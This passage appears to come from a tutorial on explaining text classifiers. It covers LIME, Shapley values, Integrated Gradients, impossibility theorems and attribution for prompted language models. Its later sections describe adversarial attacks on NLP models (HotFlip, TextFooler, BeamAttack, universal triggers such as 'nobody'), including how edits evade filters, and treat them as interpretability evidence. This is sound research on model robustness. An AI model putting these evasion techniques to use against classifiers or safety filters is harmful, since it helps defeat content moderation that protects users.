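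LIME is also insensitive to repetition, because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. For a classifier that requires both "very" and "good", LIME gives the two words the same weight however often they occur, but the anchor no longer includes "very" once it occurs five times.

LIME assumes that the classifier's output is roughly linear in the words for texts close to the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if this is wrong, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts that LIME samples, and showing the result to the user. This check is useful, but it tests the fit only on those texts.

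Even a rough approximation can expose a serious problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94 percent of new examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

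LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbations. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. Lopardo and Garreau measured average times of 0.73 seconds for LIME and 34 seconds for Anchors on long IMDB reviews with a simple logistic model.

### Shapley values average over all orders

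Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a text, we start with no words and add the words one by one, recording how much each word changes the output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

"Food" never changes the output of the hand-written classifier, so its value is zero and we need only the six orders of the other three words.

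| Order of arrival | Word that makes the text positive |
|---|---|
| good, not, bad | good |
| good, bad, not | good |
| not, good, bad | good |
| bad, good, not | good |
| not, bad, good | bad |
| bad, not, good | not |

Adding "good" changes the prediction in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. "Not" and "bad" get 1/6 each, and the values add up to 1 as required.

We can also calculate the values without listing the orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $S$ is a set that doesn't include word $i$, the Shapley value is

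$$w_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as a common basis for several attribution methods. According to Camburu and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

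Shapley values don't assume that the model is nearly linear or that its decision boundary is flat, but they depend on the model's output for every possible subset of the text's words, including subsets with very few words. Camburu and colleagues show how these small subsets can distort the scores.

One example is a hand-written model that scores a beer review's opinion of the smell. It matches each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it matches "peculiar" to the smell and returns −0.3. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar".

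"Tastes" gets about twice as much credit as "peculiar" in absolute terms, although "peculiar" is the reviewer's opinion of the smell. If we remove "Tastes", the model matches "horrible" to the smell and the score drops to −1. "Tastes" prevents this, so it gets a large positive value. The value is correct by definition, but it describes how the model scores fragments that the reviewer didn't write.

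### KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression

Exact Shapley values for a twenty-word text require more than a million model calls. Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the number of calls. Another method, Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but weights the perturbations so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

For a text of $M$ words, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the weight of a perturbation that keeps $k$ words as proportional to

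$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on both. For "not", "bad" and "good", the remaining six perturbations all have a weight of 1/3. If "not" and "bad" each get a coefficient of $t$, "good" must get $1 - 2t$ for the total to be 1. The squared errors are then:

- $4t^2$ for "good" alone
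- $t^2$ each for "not" alone and "bad" alone
- $(1-2t)^2$ for "not" with "bad"
- $t^2$ each for "good" with "not" and "good" with "bad"

Their sum is $12t^2 - 4t + 1$, which is smallest at $t = 1/6$. "Good" again gets 2/3.

LIME gives the most weight to perturbations close to the original text, but KernelSHAP gives the same high weight to a perturbation with only one word left as to one with only one word missing. In a twenty-word text, each has a weight of 0.05, while one that keeps ten words has a weight of about one millionth. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, reports that the choice of weights greatly affects how much credit each feature gets when the model is not linear.

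KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values only if it uses every perturbation. In practice, it samples perturbations in proportion to their weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper tested two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of 100 features, and found that KernelSHAP's regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over randomly sampled feature orders. Sampling random orders worked well for small or nearly linear models.

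### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods can't explain the hand-written classifier because it has no embeddings. In a neural network, one backward pass gives the gradient for every number in every word's embedding, so gradient methods take much less computation than deleting words. Users then have to combine each word's gradients into one score, for instance by adding them up.

A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not the feature's share of the prediction. Koenen and Wright (2024) illustrate this with simulated data in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. One feature has an average value of 2 and a linear effect on the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. When the feature is 2, an accurate model has a gradient of 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives 2, which is the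 feature's contribution compared with zero. Compared with the average case, its contribution is 0. None of these numbers is wrong, but a heat map doesn't show which comparison it is based on.

Gradients also fail where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A confident text classifier can behave the same way, because a probability already close to 1 hardly responds to small changes in the input.

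Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

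For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding consists of zeros. They argue that this works, even though it doesn't correspond to any real text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Most points on the line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real text either, so the method assumes that the model's behavior at those points is useful for understanding its behavior on real texts.

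"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied its attribution method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" pushed the network toward a numeric answer, as they should. The network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, an accident of the training data.

Integrated Gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, though it needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores add up to the right total and using more calculations if they don't.

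### Different scores for the same function

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide the whole change in output among the inputs, but they can divide it very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1.

On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller number. Only changes in $x_1$ affect the output, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to it. Shapley values are computed by changing one input at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. The output stays at 0 after the first change and rises to 1 after the second, whichever input comes first. Each input therefore raises the output by 1 in one of the two orders and by 0 in the other, and its Shapley value is the average,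 1/2.

Leave-one-out instead gives both inputs a score of 1, for a total of 2, because setting either one back to 0 reduces the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective. Either is defensible, since $x_1$ limits the output but the output would be 0 without $x_2$.

They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, their paper, gives new proofs, each of which singles out the method using a different set of requirements. These proofs are a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients only for users who accept the requirements.

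The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such disagreements to five choices that users often don't see.

| Choice | Question it settles | Examples of methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP, KernelSHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
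| Perturbation distribution | Which changed inputs count as nearby? | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

LRP and DeepLIFT redistribute the output backward, layer by layer, to the input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree in the minimum example because Shapley values are computed by changing the inputs one at a time, while Integrated Gradients changes them together.

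The survey distinguishes three common value functions. The first replaces absent features with one fixed reference, the second averages the model's output over many references, and the third averages it over realistic inputs that share the features present. The last two agree only if the features are statistically independent, and words in a text are not.

The third option can give credit to words that the classifier ignores, because the credit also depends on which words occur together in the reviews. Suppose that in some collection, every review that contains "food" also contains "good". The presence of "food" then guarantees a positive label, so "food" gets part of the credit even though the hand-written classifier never checks for it.

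The survey concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This seems sensible, because readers can't clearly interpret a score of 0.25 for "not" without knowing how the method removed words and what it compared the text with.

### What complete attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for a large class of methods, users can't generally conclude from a positive score that increasing a feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that changing it would have no effect, although they often do.

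The theorem covers methods that are complete, as defined earlier, and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Leave-one-out and LIME are not generally complete, since their scores in the running example total 0 and about 1.37 respectively (the LIME total is for its sampling without the weights).

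Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the current input $x = 1$. Any complete method must give the input a score of 1. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, in which case a slightly larger input could raise it further. It might climb to 2 halfway and fall back to 1, so that a slightly larger input lowers it. It might also level off before $x = 1$, so that a slightly larger input doesn't change it. The score is 1 in all three cases because it depends on the output at the two ends, not on the slope near $x = 1$.

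Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any local behavior, provided that the model type is flexible enough. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. To state the result precisely, they imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For every complete and linear method,

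$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets exactly 1, so the attribution provides no guaranteed advantage.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on the models people actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did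 well on images.

None of these experiments used text, and the proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values calculated by deleting words. Still, the two spam filters from the first section show a similar problem. The Shapley value of "free" is its average effect, which is 1/2 in both filters, so a user can't tell from the score whether deleting "free" would change the label.

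SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the requirements of completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that meeting them does not help a user infer how the model behaves near the input. The survey therefore isn't quite right to describe the theorem as proving that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

There are several ways around the result. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behavior exactly. Plain gradients correctly show the effect of a small enough change. A user can also answer a specific question by querying the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes no faster than its input, and ask whether changing any of ten features by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect such a case over 90 percent of the time without any false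 alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so repeated querying works best for narrow questions. Some questions about text need very few queries. To check whether the label depends on "good", we can delete the word and run the classifier once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In the running example, "not" and "bad" belong together because neither has any effect without the other. Either "good" or the pair is enough for a positive label, so if we score the pair as one unit, it and "good" each get a Shapley value of 1/2. Scored separately, "not" and "bad" total only 1/3. Grouping describes the rule better here, but it also shows that attributions depend on how one divides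 the text into units.

### Attributions for prompted language models

Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that a prompted language model performs a classification each time it chooses a token. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain that choice. If the answer is the single token "positive", the method measures how the words of the prompt affect that token's logit or probability. The instructions and the list of labels are also part of the prompt, so they receive scores too unless the user keeps them fixed.

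If the answer has several tokens, the usual approach is to compute an attribution for each one and add up the scores assigned to the prompt. This ignores how earlier generated tokens affect later ones. The omission matters most when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, because the prompt then influences the label partly through that reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, keeps track of this influence. It computes the scores of all earlier tokens for each generated token, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then follows the influence back to the prompt. For example, suppose the prompt contains "cold soup" and the model writes "complaint" before the label "negative". The scores might be as follows:

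| Token to explain | "cold" | "soup" | "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complaint" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| "negative" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we look only at direct influence on the label, "soup" matters more than "cold". However, "complaint" has a score of 0.6, and 80 percent of its own influence comes from "cold". The total for "cold" is therefore $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$, and the total for "soup" is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$. For longer answers, CAGE adds up the influence along every route. If the matrix $A$ contains the rescaled scores, the totals are

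$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. They report that it improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40 percent on average. For a one-token answer, CAGE gives the same result as ordinary attribution, apart from the rescaling.

Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. This is a drawback when explaining a classifier, since it hides the words that count against the label. Walker and Ewetz also describe CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

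Users of many commercial models cannot see gradients or logits. LIME and leave-one-out still work on these models because they can use a label in place of a probability. At the price Valdes Gonzalez reported for Claude on short film reviews, a LIME explanation with 1,000 perturbations would cost about 60 cents, and leave-one-out for a twenty-word review would cost little more than one cent. These costs are manageable for a few predictions but not for millions.

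Attribution is harder when the output is a long text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a surrogate model to imitate how a language model's responses depend on its prompts. They collect prompt-response pairs from the language model and train the surrogate to give genuine pairs a better score than mismatched ones. They then use the surrogate to train a small network that selects the prompt sentences most relevant to a chosen part of the response. Once trained, this network needs no further calls to the language model.

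The method scores whole sentences, so it can't identify the word in a review that led to a label. Rezaee and colleagues also describe it as observational, not causal. It explains a response without removing a sentence and querying the language model again, so a user who needs to know whether the sentence was necessary has to run that test.

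## What does an adversarial example reveal about the words a model uses?

An adversarial example is a text that has been changed slightly so that the model's label changes but a human reader's would not. Spammers can use such texts to get past a filter, but the texts are also evidence about which words a classifier relies on, because each one contains a specific edit that changes the model's label. Most adversarial attacks replace words, whereas leave-one-out and LIME delete them, so the result of an attack depends on the new words as well as the old ones.

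If $y(x)$ is the label a reader would give the text $x$, and $d$ measures the size of an edit, an ideal attack would solve

$$\min_{x'} \ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ y(x') = y(x).$$

No program can compute $y$ reliably, so attacks use substitutes for it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) want people to give the altered text the same label as the original, see the same meaning in it and find it natural to read. Their software can check only approximations of these criteria, such as whether a separate language model gives the two texts similar representations.

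### The smallest changes that reverse "Not bad, good food"

"Not bad, good food" satisfies both parts of the hand-written rule, so an edit must break both to get a negative label. The leave-one-out scores showed that no single deletion does this. Deleting "good" and either "not" or "bad" breaks both parts, leaving "bad food" or "not food".

These deletions don't produce adversarial examples, because a reader would also call "bad food" negative. We can produce one by replacing words instead. The classifier labels "Not poor, fine food" negative because it contains neither "good" nor "bad", but a reader still finds it positive. Restoring either original word brings back the positive label, so both replacements were necessary.

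"Hardly bad, fine food" also reverses the label with two replacements. One adversarial example points to "good" and "bad" and the other to "good" and "not", so each describes the rule correctly but incompletely.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed text that the model labels differently from the original, whether or not the true label has changed. "Bad food" and "Not poor, fine food" are both counterfactuals for "Not bad, good food", but only the second is an adversarial example.

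Some researchers have treated counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same thing, partly because the same optimization problem can produce both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It would have counterfactuals, since some inputs would get other labels, but no adversarial examples, since those require the model to make a mistake.

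Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. This difference matters when we use the changed words as an explanation. "Not poor, fine meal" also fools the classifier, but it replaces three words. Someone who saw only this text might conclude that the classifier relies on "food". We can remove such unnecessary edits by restoring the changed words one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the new label in place.

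### HotFlip swaps words by following the gradient

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in *HotFlip* (2017), uses gradients, so it can't attack the hand-written classifier. It tries to increase the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Testing every one-word replacement separately would take too many calls to the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them at once:

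1. Run the model on the text and compute the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each word's embedding.
2. For every position and every permitted new word, estimate the change in loss as $(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$, where $e$ is a word's embedding.
3. Make the replacement with the largest estimate.
4. If the label hasn't changed, compute new gradients for the changed text and repeat. A beam search can extend several partly changed texts at the same time.

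For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "good" is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient at its position is $(-1, 0.5)$. Replacing "good" with "fine" at $(1, 1)$ gives an estimated increase of 1, and replacing it with "decent" at $(1.5, 1)$ gives 0.5, so HotFlip would choose "fine".

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents HotFlip as a clear link between feature attribution and adversarial examples. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate how much replacing one word with another would change the loss. If the new word's embedding were all zeros, the estimate would be $-e_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$, the negative of gradient times input for the loss. HotFlip adds a second term for the new word. Like gradient attribution, the estimate can be wrong for changes as large as replacing a whole word.

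Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from 57 percent confidence in "World" to 95 percent confidence in "Sci/Tech". Such changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories by topic fell from 87.5 to 85.7 percent.

Replacing whole words is riskier because it can easily change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded stop words (very common words such as "the"). With these restrictions and at most two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the SST test sentences that their network had classified correctly.

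One of the 41 came from a negative review that calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the prediction to positive. This does not show that "good" had supported the negative label.

### TextFooler ranks words by deletion and then tries synonyms

Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, needs only the model's labels and probabilities. It works in two stages. The first ranks the words:

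1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the original label falls.
2. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score.
3. Sort the words by score and remove stop words from the list.

The second stage goes down the list and tries to replace each word:

1. Collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings, and keep those with the same part of speech.
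2. Put each candidate into the text and discard any that makes the whole text too different from the original, according to the sentence-similarity model.
3. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the original label's probability most, provided one does, and move to the next word.

TextFooler's first stage scores each word by leave-one-out attribution and adds a bonus if deleting the word changes the label. For example, if deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4, its leave-one-out score is 0.5. The label changes to "negative", whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so TextFooler adds that increase of 0.5 and gives the word a score of 1. Because TextFooler builds on leave-one-out scores, finding the same words with both methods is not independent confirmation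 that the model relies on them.

The attack was very effective against BERT:

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Jin and colleagues also attacked words in random order while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was then 68.3 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under the full attack. This is good evidence that the effect of deleting a word helps predict the effect of replacing it with a synonym.

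Other rankings work too, however. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a small logistic model on the queries from earlier attacks to predict which words lead to success, and used its coefficients to choose which words to attack first. On IMDB, this ranking reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 430 per review and lowered BERT's accuracy slightly further, to 12.1 percent, though it changed more words. As Li and Yang point out, their score no longer measures a word's contribution to the prediction. A word may be attacked first because similar attacks succeeded before, which is only weak evidence of its role in the current text.

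### The lost word and the new word

A successful replacement removes a word that may have supported the label and adds one that may count against it. In "Not poor, fine food", the whole effect comes from the removed words, because the rule doesn't check for "poor" or "fine". If we instead extend the negative text "bad food" to "bad food, not fresh", a reader still finds it negative, but the classifier returns "positive" because the text now contains both "not" and "bad". No original word was removed, so the whole effect comes from adding "not".

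For a model that returns probabilities, we can separate the two effects with one extra query. If $x'$ replaces word $w$ of the text $x$, the fall in the model's output $m$ is

$$m(x) - m(x') = \underbrace{m(x) - m(x \text{ without } w)}_{\text{losing the old word}} + \underbrace{m(x \text{ without } w) - m(x')}_{\text{adding the new word}}.$$

The first term is the leave-one-out score. Suppose the probability of "negative" for the "Enigma" review is 0.70 with "good", 0.75 with the word deleted and 0.45 with "terrific". The total fall of 0.25 is then the sum of −0.05 for deleting "good" and 0.30 for adding "terrific".

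*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) scored old and new words separately using training data. Yuan and colleagues measured each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, which compares how often the word and label occur together with how often they would by chance. When there are two labels, we call a word's PMI with the correct label minus its PMI with the other label its lean. Their score for a replacement is then the old word's lean minus the new word's lean. The table gives the leans for four replacements in film reviews, calculated from their PMI values.

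| Replacement | Correct label | Lean of the old word | Lean of the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" → "brainy" | Positive | 2.06 | −6.48 |
| "average" → "mediocre" | Positive | 0.74 | −4.32 |
| "routine" → "everyday" | Negative | 4.17 | −6.48 |
| "excellent" → "splendid" | Negative | −1.39 | −6.48 |

In all four cases, adding the new word accounts for more of the change than removing the old one. "Excellent" even leaned away from the negative label, so removing it alone should make a negative review look more negative. The leans of −6.48 suggest that "brainy", "everyday" and "splendid" each occurred with only one label in the training reviews, which can easily happen by chance if a word is rare.

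These four come from a short list of examples, so they may not be typical. PMI also describes the training data rather than the model, which is what an explanation is about. To connect the two, Yuan and colleagues attacked 63 models with replacement words chosen by PMI alone, without querying the models. The attacks succeeded on 79 percent of film reviews and 40 percent of news stories. When the replacements were chosen from the outputs of six of the 63 models, the attacks succeeded on 88 percent of film reviews and 69 percent of news stories. Word associations in the training data therefore explain much of the models' weakness on film reviews, but considerably less on news.

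An adversarial example is evidence mainly about the model it fools. Among the news classifiers, 45 percent of the examples made to fool one LSTM, an older type of neural network, also fooled other LSTMs, but only 19 percent fooled models from the BERT family. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words has less effect.

### Why a failed attack doesn't clear a word

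TextFooler would fail on "Not bad, good food" even though "Not poor, fine food" is an adversarial example. Every leave-one-out score is zero, so its ranking of the words is arbitrary. Suppose it first replaces "good" with "fine". The label stays positive, and the classifier has no probability that could fall, so TextFooler discards the replacement. It then tries "poor" for "bad" in the original text and discards that too, so it never tests both replacements together. It wouldn't try to replace "not", because it skips stop words and common lists of them include "not".

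This failure does not prove that the classifier ignores "good" and "bad". A complete search could settle the question, but a twenty-word text with 50 possible synonyms for each word has about $10^{34}$ versions, which is too many to check.

Larger searches find adversarial examples that smaller ones miss. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) keeps the ten most promising changed texts at each step, where TextFooler keeps one, and takes candidate replacements from both word embeddings and BERT. It succeeded on 97.9 percent of the short film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for TextFooler. It changed 9.7 percent of the words, while TextFooler changed 20.9 percent, so many of TextFooler's replacements were probably unnecessary.

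An attack's success depends at least as much on the edits it permits as on how it searches for them. Under strict rules, HotFlip produced adversarial examples for 2 percent of sentences. TextFooler, which accepted less similar synonyms and could replace more than two words, reduced a similar network's accuracy on short film reviews from 78.0 to 2.8 percent. Neither figure alone measures how fragile these networks are.

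Different attacks can also reverse the same prediction by replacing different words. Zhu and colleagues show four attacks on a positive review that mentions "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters". One attack changed "enormous feeling" to "excessive need". PWWS and TextFooler both replaced "generates", "feeling" and "characters", but with different substitutes. BeamAttack replaced only "empathy", with "pity". All four attacks changed BERT's prediction to negative, but this doesn't show that BERT based its original prediction on any one of these sets of words.

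### Do the changed texts keep their meaning?

Some of these edits are hard to accept as synonyms. PWWS produced "an enormous smell of empathy for its eccentric", and even "pity" is less flattering than "empathy". If a reader would also label the edited text differently, it is still a counterfactual, but it doesn't show a mistake by the model.

Jin and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of TextFooler's texts from each of two collections. The judges' labels for the original and changed texts agreed for 92 percent of the film reviews and 85 percent of the SNLI pairs. By this measure, about one in seven of the SNLI examples wasn't adversarial. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a small change can alter the correct label. For example, a sentence about a running kid implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running."

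The judges also gave the changed film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticizes asking people how similar two sentences are, because they may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. It recommends asking explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning. This criticism is fair, and it makes the 0.91 weaker evidence than it appears that the reviews kept their meaning.

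Adversarial changes can also introduce grammatical errors. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants reported that 40.6 percent of adversarial texts contained errors that were not in the originals. An automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7 percent, so attacks that rely on such software will miss many of the errors that people notice. People also introduce errors when they choose the replacements themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 34.7 percent of the texts they produced had more grammatical errors than the originals.

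An ungrammatical adversarial example still shows that a particular edit reverses the label. It is weaker evidence about how the model classifies ordinary writing, because the strangeness of the whole sentence may have caused the reversal.

### Trigger words that work on any text

All the attacks so far explain one prediction at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words that push a model toward a chosen label when added to any text. They call these sequences triggers. For a model $f$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$, the best trigger $t$ minimizes the average loss over a collection of texts:

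$$\min_t \ \mathbb{E}_x \big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big].$$

The search starts with a neutral trigger such as "the the the" in front of every text. It averages the gradients over a batch of texts and replaces the trigger's words as HotFlip would, but chooses replacements to lower the loss for the target label. It then repeats this with new batches.

Wallace and colleagues excluded words that obviously express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. Their search for a negative trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to positive film reviews reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Such a trigger is easy to notice, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) aims to find sequences that read more naturally.

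For the hand-written classifier, "good" is a trigger for the positive label. The negative label has no trigger, because adding words never turns a positive text negative. Triggers can therefore show which words push a model toward a label, but they may miss evidence in the text that the model already uses.

The clearest results come from SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on true entailments from 89.5 to 0.03 percent. The accuracy of another model, which Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search, fell from 90.9 to 0.5 percent. Most of the effect seems to come from the training data. "Nobody" was the word in the second sentences most strongly associated with contradiction, and other strongly associated words worked as triggers without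 any search. For example, "TV" reduced a model's accuracy on entailments to 1.5 percent.

This is much stronger evidence of a general pattern than one successful synonym replacement, because the same word changes thousands of predictions. But "Nobody a woman makes a purchase" isn't a normal sentence, so part of the effect could come from putting any unexpected word at the front.

Verma and Agarwal tested this in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) by comparing triggers with random words. They found the triggers with an older model and used them on ELECTRA-small, a compact model related to BERT.

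| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger | Trigger, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 92.0% |

Random words account for 19 points of the 64-point fall on entailments, but almost none of the fall on neutral pairs. The rest depends on the particular word added. For the last column, Verma and Agarwal trained the model further on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers spread evenly across the labels. This retraining removed the weakness to triggers of this kind, which suggests that the model had learned to associate these words with particular labels. The result doesn't show that the retrained model would resist triggers found by a new search.

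Contradictions were much harder to attack in both studies. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models partly judge entailment by how many words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger can't increase. Verma and Agarwal point out that contradictions often contain words that give the label away, and adding a trigger leaves those words in place. Both explanations are plausible, and the second also fits the hand-written classifier, where a trigger can add evidence but not remove it.

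Most of these experiments used models the size of BERT or smaller, so their success rates don't transfer to today's prompted language models. But the trigger test is easy to repeat on these newer models, because it requires only their labels. One can add the same word to a few hundred texts and check whether the labels shift more than they do with random words.

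## Why can the three methods name different words for the same prediction?

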